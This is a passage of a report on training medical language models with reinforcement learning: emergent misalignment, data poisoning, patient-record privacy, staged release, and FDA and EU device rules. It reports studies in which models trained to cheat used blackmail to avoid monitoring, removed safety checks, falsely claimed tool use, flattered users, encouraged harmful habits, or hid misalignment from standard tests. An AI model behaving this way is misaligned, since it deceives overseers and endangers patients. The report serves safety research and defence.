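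Turner and colleagues produced the effect in much smaller models, using training data that included bad medical advice. According to Wang and colleagues, models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers stayed coherent. In a later study, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues' *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to general questions 0.08% of the time before training, 19.75% after training on bad medical advice, and never after training on good medical advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 26.8% of 1,344 answers on subjects other than medicine were misaligned.

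OpenAI's study also used reinforcement learning, training copies of o3-mini with a grader that rewarded either insecure code or inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance. Other copies were rewarded for accurate answers, for comparison. The copies rewarded for bad answers were given only a score for each answer they wrote, with no examples of bad advice. They still became more harmful as training went on, especially those made from a version that had never had safety training. The health model was the only one that never reached the maximum reward.

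Wang and colleagues think that a model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. In their view, training a model to give bad advice strengthens a malicious character because this is an easy way to make such advice more likely, but it also makes the model behave badly in other situations. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Boosting this pattern made the original model harmful, and suppressing it made the misaligned models safer.

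### Which models and tests are affected

Models differ widely in how easily this happens. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, from deception to discrimination. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result, the average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts barely changed. The Qwen result may not mean that newer models are immune, because the training method reached only part of that model's unusual design.

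Stopping training early doesn't reliably keep a model safe when the training data is bad medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became more harmful on a general test. When trained on insecure code, only two of the 12 did so consistently, and stopping early usually prevented it. With medical advice, the harm appeared after 38.6% of training on average, and no checkpoint had both learnt 90% of the task and stayed safe. Part of this difference comes from the test, whose many questions about harm and safety are closer to bad medical advice than to code.

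The type of task also affects how bad advice spreads more than the topic does. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summaries). Bad advice in one topic spread more strongly to advice in other topics than to other tasks in the same topic. A team that trains a model to advise patients should therefore test its financial and personal advice as well as its medical summaries.

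### Flawed rewards that nobody intended

These experiments deliberately trained models to give bad advice, whereas a flawed medical reward gives most of its credit to sound advice and occasionally rewards padding, an omission or an error. Such a reward may cause much less harm outside medicine, or none. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became misaligned when 25% of its health training answers were subtly wrong, but this figure isn't a safety limit for rewards, because a rubric score that is 25% undeserved is not the same as a dataset in which one answer in four is wrong.

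No study described here trained a medical model on an ordinary reward that was flawed by accident and then tested the model's behaviour on unrelated topics. Three kinds of experiment come close.

The first concerns cheating on programming tasks. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used GRPO to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 problems that had faulty tests and included hints about how to cheat. Models that learnt to cheat also behaved worse elsewhere, for example in a test where they could use blackmail to avoid being monitored. Models trained on a repaired version of the tasks did not. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also stopped the bad behaviour from spreading. That remedy makes little sense in medicine, because the model would still learn to give bad advice.

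In OpenAI's work, an o3-mini model that had learnt to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on the main test of harmful behaviour. But it was more likely to pretend it had used a tool it didn't have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal, two behaviours that a general harm test alone would have missed.

The second kind uses ordinary human mistakes. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on real people's wrong maths answers and insecure code, harmful replies appeared mainly when the model had also become incoherent. Coherent versions gave harmful replies less than 1% of the time. This is reassuring, but the researchers used SFT and the data weren't medical advice.

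The experiment closest to medicine comes from *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), which trained 11 small models with GRPO. In one setting, the model acted as a life coach for people with problems such as substance abuse. Half of the simulated users were open to changing their behaviour, while the others wanted approval for a harmful habit. The reward was another language model's prediction of how satisfied each user would be.

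Some models learnt to encourage the vulnerable users, even though a kind, safe reply could also score well. Larger models did this less as life coaches but more as general chatbots, so a result from one product may not apply to another. Most standard safety tests failed to predict which models would behave harmfully. The researchers measured harm only in the settings used for training, so their results don't show whether it would spread to other settings.

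A slightly faulty rubric will not necessarily produce a malicious model, but asking the model a few hundred general questions before and after training takes little effort. It makes sense to test for deception and flattery as well as responses to obviously harmful requests.

### General ability, refusal and saying "I don't know"

Training can also make a model less capable. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, average scores on science questions, maths and following instructions fell by 6.7 percentage points for Ministral-3-14B and 5.9 for Gemma-3-4B, but changed by less than two points for the other six models. Changes in refusal rates ranged from a fall of 6.3 points to a rise of 3.8. These models were trained on harmful data, so good medical data may have different effects. However, fine-tuning on good medical material can also make a model less capable. *Scoring Higher, Answering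 Worse* reported a fall in exam accuracy after such training.

Rewards based on an answer key can also make a model less willing to say "I don't know", because they favour guessing. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning could cut models' refusals to answer unanswerable mathematics questions by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training questions unanswerable restored many of these refusals with little loss of accuracy. A medical team could do the same by removing an essential fact from some cases and rewarding the model for pointing out the gap. Too many such cases might make the model decline questions it could answer.

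Good training data can also cause problems. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four models on sensible advice about keeping and sharing research data. The models then applied the same advice to private data, such as the information a mobile app collects about its users. The share of bad answers about privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%, while scores on general safety tests barely changed. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help, but adding good answers about users' privacy did.

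The same could happen in medicine, though nobody has tested it. A model that learns to give doctors exact doses might also give them to someone determined to treat a dangerous infection at home, like the users in TAF-MED. The team should therefore consider who else might ask the same question and include examples of those people in both training and testing.

### Limiting drift and mixing in general data

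One common way to limit such damage is a KL penalty, which Ye and colleagues used in their training on medical calculations to keep the model from forgetting what it already knew. The other common method is to mix general examples into the medical ones. Kaczér and colleagues compared both while training the 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice:

| Protection during training | Harmful answers to general questions | Harmful answers to medical questions |
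|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.58% | 35.8% |
| 5% general examples, chosen at random | 4.42% | 52.0% |
| 5% general examples, specially selected | 1.48% | 52.4% |

The researchers selected the examples by comparing a normal model with several deliberately misaligned ones. They chose answers that were likely under the normal model but unlikely under the misaligned ones, and removed refusals because these made the trained model less coherent.

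Mixing in general data protected the model's behaviour outside medicine, but the last column shows that the model still gave just as much bad medical advice. Medical teams still need a good reward, whichever of the two methods they use. The figures come from one SFT run per method.

In a separate GRPO experiment on maths, training raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. Accuracy reached 87.7% with a KL penalty and 91.3% with 5% general examples. The penalty can reduce accuracy much more when the task is unfamiliar. When the researchers changed the meaning of symbols such as + and −, the model learnt nothing with the penalty but got about 30% or more right without it.

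Mixing in good data can also hide harmful behaviour from standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations. The model gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, but to 22.3% when it was told to answer in a code-like format. Training on 10,000 ordinary conversations afterwards didn't fully remove this behaviour. A medical team should therefore test its model with some general questions in the same format as its training prompts, for instance by placing them after a set of patient notes.

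Further training can easily get a misaligned model to pass the standard tests. Wang and colleagues cut the rate of harmful answers from a misaligned GPT-4o to 0.1% with only about 120 examples of secure code, and to 0.5% with a similar number of correct health answers. But the results of Dubiński and colleagues mean that passing these tests isn't enough to show that the model has been repaired, which is another reason to restart from an earlier checkpoint if a bad reward caused the problem.

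### Where patient records go during training

Real patient records are useful for training because they contain the gaps and contradictions that invented cases lack. They can provide prompts, reference answers, or the basis for simulated patients, as in DoctorAgent-RL.

GRPO makes many copies of patient data. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a question about one patient's record, and a grader marks each answer on 11 criteria in separate calls. The record then goes to the grader 176 times in a single step. If an outside company runs the grader, that company holds every one of those copies, at least briefly. Training logs, saved answers and the files that clinicians review may also contain the record.

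**De-identification** means removing details that could show who a patient is. Under one US standard, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and exact dates. Software can do most of this, but even a small error rate can leave identifiers in many records. If each record contains 20 identifiers and the software has an independent 99% chance of catching each one, about 18% of records, or 1,800 in a set of 10,000, will still contain at least one. A rare disease combined with an unusual job can identify someone even if the software finds every name and number.

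De-identification can also remove information needed to answer the question. If a patient's lips swell two weeks after she starts a blood pressure drug, deleting the dates removes the clue. Moving all her dates by the same number of days keeps the interval, although the shifted dates may not meet every legal standard. The team should check the answer key again after de-identification, since a missing age or date can make the correct answer impossible to work out.

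Invented patient records are safer to use than real ones, but only if they are not adapted from real cases. A language model asked to rewrite a real case may keep the rare details that make the patient recognisable.

### What a trained model remembers

Language models can memorise parts of their training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of exact passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names and phone numbers. Some of these passages had appeared in only one training document.

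The evidence on clinical notes is more reassuring but weaker. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, also from 2021, Lehman and colleagues tried to recover patients' names and conditions from a model trained on hospital notes. Simple methods didn't recover anything meaningful, though the researchers warned that better attacks might. BERT is also a small, older model that fills in missing words, so we can infer little from this result about modern chatbots.

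Reinforcement learning probably causes less memorisation than SFT. SFT on a raw discharge letter teaches the model to reproduce that letter. GRPO trains the model on its own answers, so it learns to reproduce text from a record in the prompt only if an answer that copies the text earns a high reward.

*Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (Pappu et al., 2024) found that models were much less likely to memorise data used for reinforcement learning than data used for direct fine-tuning. However, most examples memorised during an earlier fine-tuning stage remained memorised after reinforcement learning. A medical team should therefore be most careful with the worked examples it uses before GRPO starts.

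A team can test for memorisation by adding a few invented patient records with unique details to the training data. After training, the team gives the model the beginning of each invented record and checks whether it completes the rest. The team can also test whether the model completes real training records more accurately than similar records left out of training. If it does, it has memorised something. Finding no memorisation in these tests doesn't prove that nobody could extract a record, because another prompt might work.

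A stronger protection is differentially private training, which limits how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise to the updates. This gives a mathematical limit on what the model can reveal about any one record, but usually makes the model less accurate.

### Training inside the hospital

A hospital can keep its records on its own computers by training a model with publicly available weights. The grader has to run there too, or the hospital will send records outside every time the grader marks an answer. This has become more realistic because GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, has public weights, but it still needs expensive hardware and people who can run it.

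A model trained locally can still be unsafe to share, because anyone with a copy of the weights may be able to recover any records it has memorised. The hospital should protect the weights and saved checkpoints as carefully as the records, at least until it has tested for memorisation. It can also use an outside grader for invented cases and keep real records for the final local tests.

### Deliberate corruption

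Someone who wants a medical model to give bad advice, or to favour a particular product, could try to change its training documents, answer keys or rubrics. They could also submit dishonest ratings if the model is trained on users' feedback. Changing one reward criterion can affect every case that uses it.

In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the text in a general training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to give harmful medical answers, yet scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests. Checking the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

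Bad behaviour can also carry over from one training stage to the next. Khalifa and Khan (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that when 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained cheating, the model learnt to cheat and did so more during later reinforcement learning. Askin and colleagues found that a model could also pick up misalignment from a misaligned teacher model, even when the teacher only scored the words the student wrote in response to harmless prompts. The team should therefore test the teacher as well as filter the training text.

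Automatic filters work well on crude examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), an existing safety filter distinguished good career advice from bad almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998). A plausible but wrong drug dose would probably be harder to detect. The amount of bad advice is also an imperfect predictor of misalignment. Training on 5% of the bad examples produced misalignment rates from about 20% to 60%, depending on which examples the researchers chose.

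Clinicians can find widespread corruption by checking a random sample, but they would have to read many more examples to find a few targeted changes, just as they would to find rare harms in testing. To catch targeted changes, the team can record who supplied and edited each item, compare doses and drug interactions with a trusted reference, and require a second person to approve changes to answer keys and rubrics. It can also limit how much one person's feedback counts and look for groups of accounts that always give similar ratings.

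These checks also find honest mistakes, such as the wrong answer keys in MedCalc-Bench, and those are probably far more common than sabotage.

### Safeguards, evidence and costs

| Failure | Safeguard | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour outside medicine | Test general questions before and after training, some in the format of the training prompts | Strong for deliberately bad data, untested for an ordinary flawed medical reward | Low: a few hundred answers and a grader |
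| Harmful behaviour or lost ability outside medicine | Mix in about 5% selected general examples | Cut harmful answers from 19.75% to 1.48% in one SFT run | About 5% more training data, and it may hide a problem |
| Too much drift from the starting model | KL penalty | Cut harmful answers to 1.58% in the same comparison | Slower learning, especially on unfamiliar tasks |
| Confident guessing | Include unanswerable cases and reward the model for declining | Worked in mathematics | Possible refusal of answerable questions |
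| A good habit used in the wrong setting | Add examples from the neighbouring setting | Worked for privacy, untested in medicine | Someone has to foresee the setting |
| Records that identify patients | De-identify them, then have people check a sample | Established practice, but software misses some details | Staff time and some lost clinical information |
| Memorised records | Keep raw records out of SFT, and test with invented patients | Reinforcement learning memorised less in a study of code | Fewer realistic worked examples |
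| Records sent to outside companies | Train and grade inside the hospital | Follows from where the data go | Hardware, specialist staff and perhaps a weaker grader |
| Faults inherited from a teacher model | Test the teacher before using its answers or scores | Misalignment passed through harmless prompts | Low |
| Corrupted data or feedback | Track sources, check against trusted references and review random samples | Filters catch crude errors, but small targeted changes are hard to find | Many hours of clinicians' time |

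## Releasing and updating the model under medical rules

Even a thorough test can't cover every kind of patient who will use a model. Developers can limit the harm from problems they missed in testing by releasing the model in stages and gradually reducing supervision. They also have to follow medical device law, under which a retrained model may count as a changed product.

### Four stages of release

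At first, the model runs unseen alongside normal care, processing real cases without anyone acting on its output. The team compares that output with what clinicians decided. This works better for models that read records than for models that interview patients, because patients don't see the model's questions and so can't answer them.

In the supervised stage, a clinician approves every action and can stop the model, as the doctors in the AMIE study could. In a limited release, the model acts alone for a narrow group of patients, and clinicians check every case soon afterwards. After a wider release, they check only a sample of cases.

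Reasonable conditions for moving between the stages would be:

| Stage | Evidence that permits the next stage | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen | Few enough dangerous errors, by a limit set in advance, on hundreds of high-risk cases | Much worse results than in testing |
| Supervised | Clinicians rarely correct the model, and independent reviewers agree with them | A dangerous recommendation that the supervising clinician almost approved |
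| Limited release | No severe harm, and no more errors than under supervision | Severe harm linked to the model, or a new kind of dangerous error |
| Wider release | Later checks keep finding the same low error rate | Either of the above, or more errors in any one group of patients |

To reverse a stage quickly, the team has to keep the previous version ready and name someone who can switch the model off without asking permission.

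### Utah's refill pilot

Utah began a public experiment with staged release in January 2026. A chatbot from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, most for long-term conditions. It asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and passes complicated cases to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew prescriptions for controlled drugs.

Physicians review the chatbot's prescription renewals in three phases, according to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company. For the first 250 patients, they approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) requires the chatbot to show "consistent safety" before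 it moves to the next phase, but gives no figure for that standard. If none of the first 250 patients received a dangerous renewal, the true rate could still be 1.2%, or 0.24% if none of the first 1,250 did.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic describes a lighter second phase in which it checks 10% of cases. If 1% of renewals were dangerous, checking 100 would find no dangerous ones 37% of the time, while checking 1,000 would almost certainly find some.

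In the first five months, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. A second physician then reviewed those remaining cases, which raised the share of renewals accepted by at least one physician to 97%. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it covered the renewals the first physician had questioned but not those already approved.

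The physicians also based their verdicts on what the chatbot had collected, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, they probably wouldn't know about it. The patient's clinic record could fill some of these gaps, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to it. The physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent review.

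After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Outside testers who attacked the system did find possible weaknesses.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that a clinician needs to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works before every refill. The state refused because physicians were still approving every refill. That reason is sound for the first phase, but it won't apply once the chatbot renews prescriptions by itself. The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch.

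### When a model counts as a medical device

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The law exempts some software, including programs for hospital administration and certain tools that advise clinicians. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exemption for clinicians' tools in guidance that it reissued on 29 January 2026, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

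- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace or direct their judgement.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The guidance gives many examples, including these:

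| Software | Status |
|---|---|
| Lists treatments for heart failure, with enough information for a clinician to check them | Not a device |
| Suggests one antibiotic for a clinician to consider | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Warns a clinician of possible sepsis or stroke | Device, because the alert directs an urgent decision |
| Examines a picture of a skin lesion for cancer | Device, because it analyses a medical image |
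| Calculates an insulin dose for a patient with diabetes | Device, because it advises a patient and the decision is urgent |

The antibiotic example reflects the main change from the 2022 guidance, which treated software that gave a single answer as a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the new position significant but "a bit confusing". The change matters for language models because they often give a single recommendation. Since physicians disagree so often, a maker may struggle to show that only one option was appropriate.

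The fourth criterion is also hard for a language model to meet. The FDA wants clinicians to see the patient information behind a recommendation, any of that information that is missing, and how the maker tested the software. A fluent explanation isn't enough, especially from a model whose training rewarded only the final answer. The FDA also worries about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which worsens when time is short.

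Software that gives medical recommendations to patients meets the definition of a medical device, but the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. The examples in the FDA's guidance all have a narrower purpose than a general chatbot, so they don't show how the agency would treat one.

Doctronic's chatbot deals directly with patients, so on this reading it looks like a device. The company considers the chatbot part of medical practice, which states regulate, and its executives wouldn't tell reporters whether they had sought the FDA's permission (ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)). The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

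#### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. It has no general exemption for software that advises clinicians. If the software informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, the maker usually needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices.

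The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, logging and human oversight. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside assessment, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains. Its maker must then follow both device law and the AI Act. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework and applying the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent.

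The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The duties start earlier, on 2 December 2027, for a separate list of high-risk uses. That list includes systems that decide which emergency patients need care first, so the makers of some medical models may have less time than they expect.

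The cut-off for systems already on the market also moved to the new dates (SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*). Under the AI Act, the high-risk duties apply to those systems only if their design changes significantly after the cut-off, so a model that its maker keeps retraining could lose this exemption.

### Planning changes in advance

In the United States, a maker generally has to apply to the FDA again if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Another round of reinforcement learning can have that effect even when the team intends only a small change. For example, training a refill assistant to refer fewer patients to doctors may also change how it handles drug interactions.

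Filing a new application every few months would be slow, so the FDA can approve planned changes along with the original device. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which has to list the specific changes, the method for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan in detail, and the current version (2025) keeps these three parts.

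Suppose the FDA has authorised a refill assistant that its maker wants to retrain every quarter. The maker's plan could look like this, with invented figures:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain on new refill requests to reduce needless referrals, for the same drugs and kinds of patient |
| Changes not covered | New drugs, new prescriptions, different doses or a different underlying model |
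| Data | Training requests from several clinics, and test requests from other clinics that the training team can't see |
| Tests | 300 new requests that would be dangerous to approve and 1,000 ordinary ones |
| Limits | No dangerous request approved, and accuracy in each age group no more than 2 percentage points below the original version's |
| Release | Notify users, have physicians review the first 250 renewals, and keep the old version ready |

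In the first quarter, the retrained assistant makes fewer needless referrals and passes every test. The maker can release it without a new application, but has to document the change.

In the second quarter, referrals improve again, but the assistant approves one of the 300 dangerous requests. It renews lisinopril, which can harm a fetus, for a woman who has mentioned that she is pregnant. The maker has to record the failure and keep this version off the market. It can't decide afterwards that one mistake in 300 is acceptable. Under the FDA's guidance, the maker can repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a damaged test file.

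The maker wants to add injectable weight-loss drugs in the third quarter. The plan doesn't cover them, so the maker will probably need a new application. Doctronic also hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs after its system has proved safe. In a commentary on the Utah pilot, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which vendors make large changes to a product with less scrutiny than it received at the start.

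The FDA wants makers to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Without the comparison with the original, accuracy could fall by 2 points every quarter and be 8 points lower after a year, even though every version had passed its comparison with the previous one.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unsafe version will pass by chance. An assistant that approves 1% of dangerous requests has about a 5% chance of approving none in a test of 300. If the maker tests four such versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%. A maker that updates often therefore needs more test cases. It also needs new ones each time, because the team learns from every failure.

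If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and could seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. The EU AI Act treats planned changes similarly. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as one.

### Monitoring the model in use

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of ChatGPT's health responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. Automatic monitors check live traffic, which includes billions of health messages a week. This sample is much larger than any benchmark and consists of real users' questions.

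The announcement omits the starting rate and the monitors' error rate. A 71% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 2.9% or from 0.1% to 0.029%. For every billion responses, the first would leave 29 million with a flagged problem and the second 290,000.

The share of answers with at least one problem also depends on how long the answers are. Suppose 1% of a model's factual claims are wrong. An answer with 20 claims then has an 18% chance of containing an error, while an answer with five has a 4.9% chance. Shortening the answers would cut the measured rate by 73%, even though each claim would be just as likely to be wrong. OpenAI didn't report how the length of its answers had changed, so a rate per claim would be more informative.

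A monitor for factual errors can also miss the most dangerous answers. In the clinician's review of the model trained on heart questions, missed emergency referrals and failures to ask for information were both more common than incorrect facts. The monitor may make the same mistakes as the model, and it can't detect whether the patient understood the advice. If the team uses the monitor's flags as a reward, the model may learn to avoid being flagged without becoming safer.

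Clinicians therefore need to read some conversations that the monitor didn't flag. A small random sample won't find rare harms reliably. Suppose an assistant issues 10,000 renewals a month and ten are dangerous. Physicians who review a random 5% will see none of the ten about 60% of the time, and if they review 10%, they will still see none about 35% of the time. It makes sense to check a larger share of the renewals for high-risk drugs and for patients who take many medicines.

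Utah requires Doctronic to report monthly figures on approvals, refusals and agreement with physicians, along with information about complaints. Doctronic must also report any patient harm it learns about. Recording the model version with every answer would help a team like Doctronic's see whether a problem began with an update.

### When approval becomes a reward

Once a model is released, patients rate its answers and clinicians accept or reject its suggestions. This feedback is steady and easy to collect, but using it as a reward is risky, since people may approve of an answer because it is agreeable or saves them time.

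Suppose a patient asks for more blood pressure tablets and hasn't had a kidney test for two years. The model writes two answers that renew the prescription and two that ask for a test first. A busy clinician accepts the renewals with one click and rejects the test requests because tests take time to arrange. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection 0, GRPO gives the renewals an advantage of +1 and the test requests −1. The model learns to skip the test, and the acceptance rate goes up.

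The Kenyan trial shows that acceptance can be a poor measure of advice quality. Clinicians seldom followed the tool's most serious alerts in full, although experts considered most of that advice sound. A reward based on full acceptance would have penalized a lot of good advice.

Patients' approval has similar problems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. It later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. In the life-coaching experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues, some models learnt to encourage harmful habits to please simulated users.

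No study described here trained a health product on its users' ratings and then measured the harm. The closest example is Doctronic, whose physicians considered 31% of its chatbot's referrals too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can therefore "tune the system" to approve more renewals. He didn't describe the method, so it may not involve reinforcement learning.

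Some tuning may be justified, since needless referrals delay treatment. But in later phases, a physician sees every referral and can call it unnecessary, while nobody checks most of the renewals. The company could then hear about excessive caution much more often than about excessive confidence. Utah's AI office seems aware of this risk and says it isn't rushing to reduce the chatbot's caution.

A team can still use ratings to find cases worth studying. Clinicians who don't know which answer the user preferred can then judge those cases, and the team can add their verdicts to the rubric or the training data. Some contracts forbid even this use. OpenAI, for example, says it doesn't train its models on content that hospitals share with ChatGPT for Healthcare.

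### Who is answerable for errors

The rules of 2025 and 2026 settle only part of this question. In Utah, the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the developer, Doctronic, responsible for operating and monitoring the chatbot and preserves patients' right to seek compensation. Doctronic must also protect the state agencies involved from the cost of claims. However, the company's terms of service disclaim liability for the system, as *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out, and a court might have to decide whether that disclaimer is valid. The state has also agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to the agreement.

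The FDA's exemption for tools that advise clinicians assumes that the clinician makes the final decision, so a clinician who approves bad advice without checking it will probably find it hard to blame the software. But if the clinician never received the information needed to spot the error, the developer seems to bear more of the responsibility. The FDA's guidance doesn't cover compensation.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Patients harmed by a defect can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, and the manufacturer can also be liable for defects in updates it controls. A hospital that substantially modifies a model outside the manufacturer's control and puts it into service may itself count as the manufacturer. Retraining a purchased model on local records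 could therefore make a hospital liable for the model's defects.

The developer, the hospital and the doctor can still all contribute to the same error. Suppose an update makes a refill assistant less cautious, the hospital skips its monthly check, and a doctor approves a dangerous renewal after reading it for five seconds. Neither the FDA's guidance nor Utah's agreement determines how a court should divide the blame. A hospital can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing with the developer in advance on who tests each update, who monitors the results and who can stop the system. It should also record the model version, the information the doctor saw and the doctor's decision.
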